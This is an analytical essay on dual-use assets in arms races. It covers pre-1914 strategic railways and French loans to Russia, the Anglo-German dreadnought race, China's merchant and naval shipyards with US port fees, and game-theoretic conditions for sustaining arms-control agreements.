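The railways of continental Europe before 1914 earned money and frightened neighbours, which is the most destabilising combination in the modified Richardson equations. Their total length, however, is a poor guide to whether there was a race. European track nearly tripled, from 105,000 kilometres in 1870 to 290,000 in 1914, according to Paul Ham's *War by train timetable*. Generals prized double track, and by 1914 it made up 27 per cent of the lines in Russia, 38 per cent in Germany and 43 per cent in France. But Britain had the highest share, 56 per cent, although it had no rival across a land frontier, so trade alone could evidently produce a double-tracked network. Identifying the rivalry requires looking at who wanted particular lines and who paid for them.

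### How did track set the speed of an army?

Armies went to war in two steps. Mobilisation called up the reservists and brought each unit to full strength, and concentration then carried the units to the frontier. An army corps of 40,000 to 70,000 men needed about 130 trains, according to French staff papers that Luntinen (1984) describes in *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*. The same papers estimate how many military trains a Russian line could take:

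| Type of line | Military trains a day | Days to carry one corps |
|---|---|---|
| Single track | 8–14 | 9–16 |
| Double track | 18–30 | 4–7 |
| Double track with block signalling | 36 | just under 4 |

On a single track, loaded trains have to wait in sidings while empty ones come back, so a second track can more than double the traffic. Block signalling lets trains follow each other closely by allowing only one at a time into each section of line. Traffic also depends on the sidings and platforms at the far end, because trains that cannot unload hold up everything behind them. The railways needed five or six days to switch from civilian to military use, and even then kept a quarter of their capacity for civilians.

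Russia had eight lines from the interior to its western frontier, so each had to carry several corps. Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, writes that Russia needed a month or more to concentrate its army, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary. The whole army would have needed that long, but under the 1912 plan 38.5 of its 54.5 regular infantry divisions would have been in place by the fifteenth day, and the last of them only by the thirty-sixth. Russia was also not slower than Austria-Hungary alone. Its railways could run 260 or more trains a day to the front, and the Austro-Hungarian railways 153, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy.

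### Did soldiers and merchants want the same lines?

A commercial operator wants railways that link mines, ports and cities and fill trains in both directions all year. A general wants a direct line from the interior to a large unloading station near the frontier, even if the line is half empty until a crisis. Many trunk lines suit both, but the two can disagree completely about what to build near a border.

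After Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, only two major lines joined it to central France, with the Vosges mountains between them. Merchants and industrialists on both sides wanted a line through the mountains, and their lobby publicised nine possible routes. French military planners rejected all nine because any of them might have given a German army quick access to the fortress of Épinal (Mitchell 1992, *The Great Train Race*). They proposed a tenth route that stayed on French soil. The dispute was still unresolved when war broke out in 1914.

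So rivalry led to fewer railways in the Vosges. The models in the earlier sections do not account for this, because in them a dual-use asset strengthens only its owner. But a line across a frontier can carry either army. Defence budgets also leave out the trade lost when such a line is not built.

### France and Germany after 1870

Better use of railways helped the German states put twice as many troops as France into the opening battles of 1870. France responded in the late 1870s with the Freycinet Plan, named after the minister of public works. The plan subsidised secondary lines and designated a network of nearly 8,000 kilometres that, in Mitchell's account, also served as covert military connections. France built 587 kilometres of track a year in 1868–79 and 1,128 a year in 1880–85.

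That looks like a reaction to defeat, but not like the start of an accelerating race. The yearly figure dropped to 666 kilometres in 1886–92 and 322 in 1893–1906, although Germany was still the main enemy and still building. Mitchell dates the end of the surge to the French stock market crash of 1882. Even an asset that was supposed to pay for itself therefore depended on investors. The best routes may also have been taken by then.

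Kilometres of track understate the military effort, because France was also strengthening its trunk lines to the north-eastern border. According to Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, France may have matched or even passed Germany by 1890 in the capacity to move troops there. If so, the Franco-German race in track had more or less levelled off two decades before the war.

From about 1900 France bought a third of its locomotives from its rival, Germany, where factories built 1,500 a year while French ones built 350 to 500. The French government objected, but the private railway companies replied that their first duty was to their investors. The two countries' railways also competed for purely commercial traffic. The Mont Cenis tunnel had sent trade between Italy and the north over French track, until the St Gotthard tunnel opened in 1882 and drew much of it to the Rhine.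 Some of a railway's earnings can therefore come at a neighbour's expense, which a single figure for civilian yield, θ, does not capture.

### French money and Russian track

France also allied with Russia. Collins (1973), in *The Franco-Russian Alliance and Russian Railways, 1891–1914*, argues that France did so because it feared Germany, while Russia mainly wanted capital for its industry. In 1891 *Le Figaro* was urging that patriotism be tied to French savers' financial interest, but savers remained cautious, according to the French Ministry of Defence's history *Alliance franco russe*.

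The Franco-Russian alliance had a military weakness that only railways could fix. In 1900 the French general staff expected the decisive battle in the west between the fifteenth and eighteenth days of mobilization, but Russia would not have its promised 700,000 men ready to attack Germany until the twenty-eighth. If Germany won that battle, it would have about ten days to move its troops east before the Russians were ready.

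Théophile Delcassé, the French foreign minister, took the problem to the emperor, Nicholas II, in 1899 and again in 1901. In 1902 the Russian chief of staff promised a 1,100-kilometre line from Bologoe to Sedlec, near Warsaw, and an 1,881-kilometre line from Orenburg to Tashkent, which would let Russia threaten British India. By 1904 both were in trouble, because Russia was spending its money on the Far East, and the finance minister, Sergei Witte, had moved men and funds from the Tashkent line to the Siberian railway. That year France also settled its colonial disputes with Britain, so the Tashkent line lost most of its military value for France, which had asked for it, but kept any value it had for trade.

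Russian concentration became much faster all the same, at least on paper:

| Date of estimate | Force | Ready by day |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | Army ready to fight Germany and Austria-Hungary | 50–70 |
| 1900 | 700,000 men against Germany | 28 |
| 1903 | First 350,000 men | 12 |
| 1913 | 800,000 men against Germany | 15 |

The later entries are promises Russia made to an ally that controlled its credit, so they may be optimistic. In 1912 French officers still thought a full Russian offensive could not begin before the twenty-third day.

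That year they drew up a list of improvements. Doubling two of the eight lines would save four days, and the approaches to Warsaw and Brest needed four tracks. They also wanted Russia to convert the European-gauge lines west of Warsaw to its own wider gauge, so that Russian trains could continue towards Germany. Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, took the list to St Petersburg. Delcassé, who became ambassador there in 1913, noted that France could always add a "useful word" when it authorised Russia's yearly loan.

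Under the resulting terms, Russia would borrow 500 million francs a year and build 5,330 kilometres of strategic lines within four years. It also planned about the same length of commercial lines. The whole programme would add some 11,000 kilometres and cost 2.5 billion francs over five or six years, or about 230,000 francs a kilometre.

Stevenson dates the railway agreement to December 1913 and reports that by 1917–18 it would have let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. That figure comes from two letters from Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the German general staff, to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, so it is better evidence of what German leaders feared than of what Russian engineers could have achieved.

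A rough calculation shows why it would have worried them. Suppose Russia could start its full offensive on the twenty-third day, and new track could not shorten the first six days, which went on mobilising the railways. Cutting the other 17 days by 30 per cent would bring the offensive forward to the eighteenth day. Russia would then be attacking in full strength as the battle in France was being decided, rather than five to eight days later. That would have removed most of the interval needed to fight one enemy at a time.

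In 1914, Germany planned new trunk railways and fortifications in the east. Austria-Hungary also considered a railway programme, though its concern was Bosnia-Herzegovina, where it feared Serbia. War began before either programme got far, so the case shows what one side did and only the start of the other side's response.

### How productive were the strategic lines?

The bargaining over routes gives a rough answer, though a full one would compare each line's earnings with its cost. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister and finance minister, welcomed the French loan because he knew of no other way to pay for the railways that a growing economy needed. He was less pleased with the length of the strategic lines and tried to replace some of them with more economically useful ones. He therefore judged the civilian yield of at least some strategic lines to be below 1. He still accepted the bargain,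 which suggests that the package as a whole was worth having.

The civilian benefit must have varied a great deal. Russian railways were short of capacity, and Cvetkovski reports that 6.8 per cent of mining freight went unshipped in the second half of 1913 and 7.7 per cent in the first half of 1914. A second track on a busy line deep inside Russia, such as the one from Penza to Smolensk, would probably have helped clear such a backlog, while four tracks on the last stretch to Brest would have done less. Widening the gauge west of Warsaw may even have harmed trade by moving the change of gauge to the frontier.

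How much Russia gained depends on what France would have done otherwise. If a kilometre of strategic line was worth half as much to civilians as a kilometre of commercial line, the 5,330 kilometres of strategic track and an equal length of commercial track were together worth as much to them as about 8,000 kilometres of commercial line. If France would have lent the same money without conditions, Russia lost the equivalent of about 2,700 kilometres of commercial line because of the military motive. If France lent only for the sake of the alliance, Russia gained the full 8,000, less the cost of repaying the loan. Kokovtsov's lack of alternatives suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

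Russia's economy would probably have grown at much the same rate without the strategic lines. They would have added less than 8 per cent to a network of 71,000 kilometres, and Stevenson attributes the recovery in Russian revenue after 1909 to good harvests. The railways' military purpose did more for growth by giving Russia access to the Paris loan market than by influencing the choice of routes.

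Strategic railways could also save money on soldiers. Russia was short of funds after its war with Turkey in 1877–78 and restricted its railway spending. To compensate, it raised its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men in 1883 to 610,000 in 1893. A garrison costs money and adds nothing to civilian output. Faster trains allow an army to keep more of its men further back. In 1910 Russia moved the centre of its peacetime deployment eastwards, though the army as a whole went on growing.

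In wartime, military use of the railways displaced civilian use. The Russian army took over about a third of the country's wagons and locomotives, and in the second half of 1914 non-military shipments fell by an average of 16 per cent and timber shipments by 44 per cent.

### Did fear of Russian railways lead Germany to war?

German leaders had Russian growth in mind. Moltke's second letter is dated 11 July 1914, two weeks after the assassination at Sarajevo. A week before that letter, the general staff had produced a paper titled "The growing power of Russia". In Luntinen's view, Germany did not defend peace resolutely that July partly because it expected the Russian army to grow stronger, which is a motive for preventive war.

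Stevenson's account gives railways a smaller role. In the land race of 1910–14, governments competed mainly in trained manpower and readiness, by calling up more men, keeping them longer and mobilising them faster. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Russia's Great Programme of 1914 was to enlarge the army, according to Luntinen from 1.28 million men in peacetime to 1.7 million by 1917. France had lengthened military service, and Belgium was reinforcing the fortresses that Germany had to take quickly. All these changes would take full effect between about 1916 and 1918, so Germany would still have feared decline without the railway agreement.

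But the effects of more troops and more track are hard to separate. Russia intended to add six army corps in Europe. Moving all of them from the interior would have taken 780 trains, which at 260 trains a day would have occupied the entire network for three days. Without new track, a larger Russian army would have taken longer to arrive. The railways mattered because they made Russia's large army a threat within the few weeks that German planners cared about.

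The expected shift did not force anyone to fight. In the spring of 1914 the German leadership was still considering more railways, fortresses and conscripts. These would have been difficult, though not impossible, to fund. The Reich was in deficit and had paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes. Stevenson concludes that the arms race was necessary for the war and critical to its timing, but far from sufficient to cause it.

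An earlier race supports that reading. Between 1887 and 1893 France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia all expanded their armies, and German generals also feared then that rivals would overtake them. In 1887 Moltke's uncle, Moltke the Elder, recommended a preventive war against Russia, but Bismarck, then chancellor, refused. The general staff also doubted that it could win quickly, partly because of the French fortresses. Both sides had more arms by the end of the race, but they did not go to war.

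France had far more experience of relative decline. Its economy was about the same size as Germany's just before the war of 1870, but Germany's was 64 per cent larger by 1913, according to The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI*. The gap opened because Germany's population grew faster; output per head was almost identical in the two countries throughout. France fell behind for more than forty years without starting a preventive war, and looked for an ally instead. The bargaining models predict this when power shifts slowly.

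### Could anyone have limited railways?

Neither Stevenson nor Mitchell mentions a proposal to limit railways, and it is hard to see how one would have worked. A ceiling on kilometres would have stopped Russia from moving its coal and grain, but still let it add second tracks where the army wanted them. A limit on double track would have restricted the busiest commercial lines first. Even a ban on strategic lines would have required the two sides to agree on which lines were strategic, and some of the commercial lines in the 1913 programme were also useful to the army.

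Governments negotiated over railways to connect them, not to limit them. At conferences in Bern in 1882 and 1886, Germany pressed for a common gauge for continental track. France objected that altering its slightly broader gauge would cost too much, and the Swiss found a compromise allowing a tolerance of 30 millimetres. In France, Georges Clemenceau worried that falling behind in railway technology was a military danger. He and the merchants both had reason to want more and better railways, so there was no obvious constituency for fewer. The nearest thing to restraint was the gap in the Vosges, which French planners kept open to protect a fortress, without asking Germany for anything in return.

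### What did the loan and the completion date change?

In most of the models, each state pays for its own arms, so cost restrains it. French loans loosened that restraint for Russia, though Russia would eventually have to repay them. The loans also helped France, which had a much lower birth rate than Germany and could not easily find more conscripts. French savers could instead pay for track that would bring Russian conscripts to the front. A rival that watched only the Russian budget would have underestimated how fast Russia could build.

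French loans gave France only partial control over Russian railway building. Witte diverted funds in the early 1900s, and Kokovtsov bargained over routes through the second half of 1913. France's conditions worked better once it attached them to a specific loan, with named lines and a four-year deadline. An ally's money is therefore most likely to speed up a race when the borrower has no other lender and the lender can check what it is paying for.

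Slow railway construction gave Germany several years to build its own lines, raise more men or seek a settlement. But it also gave Germany a temporary lead, because army laws took effect faster than railways could be built. By March 1914 Moltke could tell Bethmann that Germany's 1913 law was already largely in force, while France's longer service had for the moment filled its army with raw recruits. Russia's new lines were still three or four years away. A side that can expand faster than its rival may therefore hold a lead that it knows will not last.

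A known completion date made that peak easier to see. In the model of van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, governments arm less when each can see the other's existing stock. The 1913 programme revealed a future stock while the present one was still small. This could have helped the two sides negotiate, since each knew roughly what it would face in 1917. But German generals could also see how long they had before the programme was complete, and in July 1914 they used the forecast as a reason to fight early.

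## What does shipbuilding show about commercial and naval strength?

A railway carries troops itself, but a shipyard matters in war mainly for the ships it builds and repairs. A yard can support itself by building merchant ships, but any battleships it builds add almost nothing to civilian output. A naval race is therefore a race in pure weapons built by a dual-use industry. A treaty can limit warships without limiting shipyards, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did.

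### How do merchant orders help a navy?

A shipyard has to pay for its docks, cranes and core of skilled workers whether or not it is building anything. In an invented example, these fixed costs are $400 million a year, and the navy orders two destroyers a year that each need another $600 million of steel, labour and weapons. Each destroyer costs $800 million if the navy is the only customer, but $650 million if merchant orders cover three-quarters of the fixed costs, so the same naval budget buys 23 per cent more ships.

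Building both merchant and naval ships can also keep a yard's workload steadier. *Murky Waters*, a study of Chinese shipyards by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how merchant orders keep production lines busy in peacetime and naval orders help to fill them when the shipping market slumps. In a war, the government can use merchant berths to build and repair warships.

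The country saves money only if the merchant ships cover their own costs. If the government has to give the yard $300 million a year to attract those orders, the destroyers look cheaper in the navy's accounts but the country has saved nothing. Funaiole (2026) told Congress in *Charting a New Course* that warships and merchant ships have very different designs and construction needs, so a yard that builds both may also be less efficient at each.

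### How far did Britain's yards let it outbuild Germany?

Britain had the largest share of commercial shipbuilding for most of the nineteenth century and much of the twentieth, according to Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*. Its warship yards were also the fastest in the world around 1900. According to Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the Admiralty, which ran the navy, thought this speed meant that if a rival enlarged its building programme, Britain could enlarge its own by more and probably finish its ships first despite starting later.

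Fast shipyards let a government wait to see what its rival builds. Suppose a British battleship took 24 months to build and a German one took 36. Britain could wait a year after Germany laid a keel and still finish its own ship at the same time. If Germany also needed only 24 months, Britain would have to start at once. If Germany had also secretly collected the guns and armour beforehand, it could build faster still, and Britain would finish later even if it started the same day.

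Between 1905 and 1908 the Admiralty came to believe that this lead was disappearing. In 1906 Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured the German yards and estimated that they could build twelve capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) in two years and nine months, along with 34 small cruisers and 99 destroyers. If speed were the only aim, six yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship in two years. Britain had built HMS Dreadnought, the first of the new type, in 14 months according to the Military Wiki, but the build time for one ship is a poor guide to how quickly the same industry could build eight.

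Dumas's figures caused little alarm at first, because a battleship's heavy guns and turrets took longer to build than its hull. Merchant orders do not help a country make guns or turrets. Germany got them mainly from Krupp, which spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its works at Essen between 1903 and 1908. H. H. Mulliner, one of the Admiralty's informants about Krupp, managed a British ordnance firm that stood to gain from a bigger naval budget. The Controller of the Navy asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

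Late in 1908 reports reached London that German builders were already assembling materials for ships they were not due to start until April 1909. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 British ones. Now 17 seemed likely and 21 possible. The public demanded eight new ships in 1909, compared with two the year before, and after months of argument the cabinet agreed to a large programme. The German acceleration never came, and many historians have treated the evidence for it as flimsy or even contrived, though Seligmann takes it more seriously. Whether or not the evidence was sound, once the Admiralty doubted that it could build faster than Germany, it had to react to rumours about orders rather than wait for keels to be laid.

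Dumas's estimate implies that German yards could build about 4.4 capital ships a year. That was enough for the four required by the German navy law of 1908, but left little spare capacity to respond to a British programme of eight. Money was probably the tighter limit. The Dreadnought cost £1.85 million and HMS Queen Elizabeth, planned in 1912, cost £4 million, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. At those British prices, the cost of building four ships a year would have risen from £7.4 million to £16 million.

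Britain funded its fleet through the People's Budget, which raised taxes but caused a constitutional crisis. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) describes how political obstacles in Germany made it increasingly hard to raise revenue for the fleet, while critics wanted to put the army first again. Admiral Tirpitz, who designed the German programme, had aimed for two capital ships to every three British ones. In 1914 Germany had 26 dreadnoughts built or under construction, 58 per cent of Britain's 45. Germany had enough heavy industry, since by then it made more than twice as much steel as Britain.

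Britain's yards made a rapid response possible and its tax system paid for it, but the sources do not show how much of the yards' speed came from merchant work. Cost was the main restraint on the race in warships, much as Richardson would have expected. The industry that built the ships also made the race harder to stop. Bönker notes that any real cut threatened the firms that built the fleets, and those firms had allies in politics and the press. Talks on limiting the fleets, including a visit to Berlin by the British war minister, Richard Haldane, in February 1912, failed because neither side would accept a deal that put it at a disadvantage.

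### How closely do China's merchant and naval yards overlap?

China's share of world commercial shipbuilding rose from less than 5 per cent in 2000 to more than 53 per cent in 2025, according to Funaiole. The American share was 0.11 per cent in 2024 and effectively zero in 2025. Funaiole and Hart report in *Are U.S. Policies Eroding China's Dominance in Shipbuilding?* that one state-owned group, the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than all American yards had built since the end of the Second World War.

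That comparison covers only merchant ships, and the United States has not been a major builder of those for more than fifty years. Tonnage is also a poor measure of naval capacity, because a bulk carrier is mostly empty hold while a destroyer is packed with weapons and electronics. CSSC matters to the balance of power because it is also the main builder of China's warships.

In March 2025 CSIS sorted 307 Chinese yards by their ties to the military. The table covers merchant ships built from 2019 to 2024, measured in gross tons, a unit of internal volume:

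| Type of yard | Number | Share of commercial output (%) | Output per yard (million gross tons) | Sold to foreign buyers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSSC, builds warships | 12 | 17 | 2.3 | 75 |
| CSSC, other military ties | 23 | 23 | 1.6 | 76 |
| Other state-owned | 46 | 24 | 0.9 | 58 |
| Private or foreign-owned | 226 | 36 | 0.3 | 71 |

Funaiole told Congress that CSSC owns 15 per cent of China's shipyards and produces roughly 40 per cent of the tonnage. The table puts its share of yards at only 11 per cent (35 of 307), so output is even more concentrated than his testimony suggests. Only 12 of the 35 are known to build warships. About five-sixths of China's merchant tonnage comes from yards with no known warship production, though the government could draw on many of those yards in a long war.

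The biggest yards build both merchant ships and warships. Satellite pictures of Changxing Island in Shanghai show dozens of them under construction on the same site. Between 2019 and 2024, the 12 warship yards sold 305 merchant ships to foreign firms. One of those yards, Hudong-Zhonghua, signed a contract worth nearly $6 billion in 2024 to build 18 gas carriers for QatarEnergy. CSSC has been spending $5 billion on new docks, halls and research centres at Changxing and at its base in Guangzhou. Concentrating so much work on two sites may make it cheaper, but an enemy would also need to hit fewer targets to disrupt it.

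CSIS sees "clear evidence" that revenue from foreign orders pays for this expansion. If so, the yards have a positive ρ, because their owner reinvests civilian earnings in more of the same asset. Funaiole was more cautious in 2026, saying that nobody can trace individual revenue streams through the state-owned industry and that the money "likely" helps cover shared fixed costs. The cautious version seems right, because state banks also lend to the big shipbuilders at below-market rates and could have financed the docks without the foreign revenue.

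Foreign technology has been easier to trace into Chinese warships than foreign money. Between 2010 and 2025, Chinese factories built about 210 French- and German-designed diesel engines under licence for 105 frigates and destroyers, according to arms-transfer data that Funaiole cites.

### What did the subsidised yards return?

Much of China's growth in shipbuilding did not cover its costs. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that Chinese governments gave the industry $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013. There are no systematic figures on the subsidies, so the economists inferred them from the behaviour of the yards. They estimated the costs of building ships, expanding yards and opening new ones before the subsidy policy began, then worked out how far those costs must have fallen to explain the boom that followed.

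The subsidies raised China's share of the world market from 29 to 42 per cent, but 70 per cent of the extra output displaced production at Japanese and South Korean yards. For every dollar of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders earned only 18 cents of extra profit over the long run. If only those profits are counted, the expansion had a civilian yield of about 0.2, and China paid a net $75 billion or so for any other benefits.

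China's shipbuilding subsidies also increased the supply of ships, which lowered freight rates. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the lower rates raised China's trade by about 5 per cent, or $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. If each extra dollar of trade was worth more than about 6 cents to China, the policy paid for itself without any military benefit. The researchers did not estimate that value, and the $144 billion is trade, not income. Foreign shipowners got a large part of the benefit, because China exported more than 80 per cent of the ships.

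The waste came mostly from cheap land and easy licences for new yards, which took 69 per cent of the money and attracted small, inefficient firms. Many of these stood idle after the financial crisis, and the number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. Idle yards that have lost their welders are of little use as a military reserve. China also paid out 90 per cent of its subsidies in the boom years, although in simulations that subsidised only production and investment, a dollar returned 38 cents during the boom and 70 cents during the slump. A government that wanted yards mainly for war would probably have done better to support fewer and larger ones through the bad years, as China later began to do with a list of approved firms.

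The naval return is harder to measure. Barwick and colleagues identify 13 yards that build both naval and commercial ships. Deliveries of both kinds from these yards rose several-fold between 2006 and 2013, and naval deliveries seem to have sped up after the financial crisis. That fits the idea that naval orders fill a yard when merchant orders fall. But a navy with a growing budget would have ordered more ships anyway, and Barwick and colleagues call the evidence only "suggestive".

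### Does a large merchant industry produce a strong navy?

In 2003 South Korea took 42 per cent of the world's ship orders, Japan 32 per cent and China 14 per cent, according to Barwick and colleagues. Neither South Korea nor Japan had a navy close to the size of America's, although the United States built almost no merchant ships. Good shipyards make warships cheaper, but a government still has to want the warships and pay for them. Both countries were also allied with the United States, so they had less need for a large fleet of their own. In the invented example, merchant work let a navy buy 23 per cent more destroyers for the same money. A country with that advantage and a fifth of its rival's naval budget would still get only a quarter as many destroyers as its rival.

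The United States lacks the ability to build more warships quickly. According to CIMSEC's *Shipbuilding*, an essay collection on naval policy, American yards can handle only a few at a time, and the navy ended its Constellation frigate programme, with two ships under construction, when the price of each frigate approached that of a destroyer. The Chinese navy already has more ships than the American one, and Funaiole cites a projection of about 425 by 2030, though the American fleet keeps important technological advantages. A large merchant shipbuilding industry would matter most in a long war, when each side had to replace and repair ships.

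The United States could in principle use its allies' yards. South Korean firms are investing in American shipbuilding, and one of them, Hanwha, bought a yard in Philadelphia for $100 million and announced a $5 billion expansion. Building American warships in South Korea would be quicker, but it requires a presidential waiver. *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee sought to abolish the waiver.

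Merchant ships are themselves a military asset because they carry armies and fuel across oceans. In *Forging a United Front to China's Maritime Threat*, Sadler (2026), a retired American naval captain, describes exercises in which Chinese civilian car ferries, refitted to carry tanks, launched amphibious vehicles at sea. In a 2019 American exercise, only 64 per cent of 61 reserve transport ships were ready on time.

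A country can own a merchant fleet without having its own shipyards, because it can buy ships abroad. Sadler estimates that the United States is short 1,315 ships, but 960 of those are container ships meant to reduce its dependence on Chinese-controlled shipping. Most of the missing ships would therefore serve to keep trade going in a crisis, and the number needed to move an army is much smaller.

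### Why do foreign shipowners pay for a rival's yards?

Chinese yards often deliver sooner and charge less, and yards elsewhere have little spare capacity for large or complex ships. Chinese yards that build warships also have customers from Japan, South Korea, France, Greece and Denmark, all American allies. According to CSIS, these yards built more than 15 per cent of the fleet of Evergreen, a Taiwanese shipping line. Sadler notes that some shipping companies, including the American firm Matson, have their American-flagged ships maintained in Chinese yards despite a 50 per cent duty on the work.

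A shipowner who buys from a Chinese yard keeps the whole saving and bears almost none of the military cost. Suppose a shipping line saves $20 million by ordering from a China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) yard, and the order strengthens the Chinese navy enough that rival governments must spend $30 million to offset it. The purchase leaves China's rivals worse off as a group, but the line pays only a tiny part of the $30 million through its taxes. If it refuses the deal, another line will probably take the building slot. Subsidies make the deal more tempting because Chinese taxpayers cover part of the price.

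A fee on Chinese-built ships that call at American ports is one way to make owners pay. In the example it would have to cost more than $20 million over the ship's life to change the decision, and an owner who can put the ship on routes to other countries may pay much less. The United States opened an investigation into Chinese shipbuilding in April 2024 and announced its proposed fees in February 2025. Orders reacted well before anyone owed a fee:

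| Period | China's share of new orders (%) |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | over 75 |
| March–May 2025 | under 30 |
| June 2025 | over 65 |
| August 2025 | 84 |

Orders at yards outside China stayed roughly steady during the spring slump, which Funaiole and Hart take as a sign that the threatened fees were deterring purchases from China. The steady orders also suggest that few buyers switched to Japan or South Korea. If orders elsewhere were constant while China's share fell from 65 to 30 per cent, the world total must have halved. Many shipowners had probably rushed to order in 2024 and then waited to see the final rules. Once they judged the fees bearable, they went back to Chinese yards.

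The fees were in force for only about four weeks. They were due to start on 14 October 2025, and the United States suspended them on 10 November under a trade deal with China. *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 9 January 2027, so the fees could return the next day. China has suspended its own fees on American ships until 10 January, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of special port fees on U.S. ships* (2026).

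Opponents of the American suspension of port fees argue that it weakens the incentive to invest in American yards. A coalition of shipping, farm, factory and retail groups wants the suspension made permanent because the fees would raise transport costs and could not rebuild the industry by themselves, according to Ship & Bunker's *WSC Joins Call to Permanently Suspend US Port Fees on Chinese-Linked Ships* (2026). The coalition's members would bear some of those costs, but the order figures support their claim that fees alone could not rebuild the industry. A yard needs years of work to justify a new dock, and a fee that comes up for renewal every few months gives investors very little assurance of that work.

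The proposed SHIPS for America Act would address this more directly by supporting American yards, crews and training. It would also charge higher fees on ships from CSSC's yards than on other Chinese-built ships, which is closer to taxing the military harm. Congress had not passed it by the end of October 2026. Schuler (2026), in *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act*, reports that the House had put parts of the bill into its annual defence bill and that 119 members of the two chambers were asking for more of it to be included. Negotiators had not settled the final text. The prospect of higher fees does not seem to have deterred buyers. In the first eight months of 2025, CSSC won more than 40 per cent of the orders placed at Chinese yards, at least as large a share as in earlier years.

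## Why are dual-use assets hard to limit by agreement?

An agreement to limit railways or shipyards saves less than a ban on pure weapons, because these assets pay back much of their cost. It is also harder to police, because each government has to distinguish permitted civilian building from forbidden military building and may need to send inspectors into places its rival has good reason to keep closed.

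### When is restraint worth keeping?

A civilian yield weakens restraint in the repeated guns-versus-butter game. The case of a complete ban gives a simple formula for how much, which extends the baseline game and does not come from a published model. Suppose two states agree to hold no militarily useful assets. Each puts its one unit of resources into purely civilian assets and consumes 1 per period. A state that secretly builds a few arms can capture almost everything both countries produce, so it consumes up to 2 in the period before its rival finds out. The race then resumes for good, and each state consumes p per period. As in the one-period game, p is 0.5 if the civilian yield, θ, is 0.5 or less, and equals θ if the yield is higher.

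A state that cheats therefore gains 1 once and loses 1 − p in every later period. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period's consumption relative to this period's. All the later periods together then count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, so restraint holds if

(1 − p) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(2 − p)

With pure weapons, a state that cheats loses 0.5 in each later period. To cancel the gain from cheating, the later periods together must count twice as much as the present, which requires a δ of 0.67. At a yield of 0.75, the state loses only 0.25 a period, so the later periods must count four times as much as the present, and δ must be 0.80. If racing causes no loss, p is 1 and a state keeps the agreement only if it cares about the next period as much as this one.

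If cheating goes undetected for two periods, the state gains an extra 1 in each and the punishment starts one period later. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/(2 − p), and for n periods it is δⁿ ≥ 1/(2 − p).

| Civilian yield, θ | Consumption in the race, p | Lowest δ if cheating goes unseen for one period | Lowest δ if it goes unseen for two | Longest unseen cheating the agreement survives at δ = 0.95 (periods) |
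|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 7.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows, for each yield, how long cheating can go undetected before a ban becomes unsustainable. If a period is a year, two fairly patient states can sustain a ban on pure weapons even if cheating would go unnoticed for almost eight years, but for assets with a yield of 0.9 they would have to detect it in less than two years.

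This contest function exaggerates the temptation to cheat, because it lets a state with one rifle take everything from an unarmed neighbour. If cheating brings in 1.2 instead of 2, the lowest δ falls to 0.29 for pure weapons and 0.44 at a yield of 0.75, but it is still 1 when racing costs nothing. The exact thresholds are therefore unreliable, but they rise with θ in either case.

Letting both sides keep some arms also reduces the temptation, but less so when the arms are productive. If each state may put a tenth of its resources into arms, as in the earlier example, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.43 for pure weapons, but only from 0.83 to 0.78 for arms with a yield of 0.8.

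### Why don't inspections solve the problem?

If a state let its rival look anywhere at any time, cheating would come to light almost at once. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to this. In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it, and can respond with war or with arms of its own. An attempt to arm succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watching state still notices it with probability τ. An agreement saves the two sides S, the cost of the arms race or war they would otherwise have, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. Arming costs k. A state that succeeds is better off by G than one that is caught and punished. Leaving discounting aside, the agreement deters cheating if

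[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The term in brackets is the chance that the state loses the reward, which it also loses if its attempt succeeds, because success reveals the cheating. With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, cheating has an expected gain of 5, so deterring it requires at least an even chance of losing the reward of 10, and therefore a τ of at least 0.375. If the state could convert civilian assets to military use faster, so that λ rose to 0.3, the required τ would rise to 0.71.

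Coe and Vaynman point out that dual use lowers τ by making it harder for outsiders to tell cheating from compliance. Their model leaves out civilian yield, which would also raise the τ an agreement needs. If the arms earned back part of their cost, k might fall to 0.2 and S to 6. The expected gain from cheating would then be 5.8, with only 6 at risk, and τ would have to be about 0.96.

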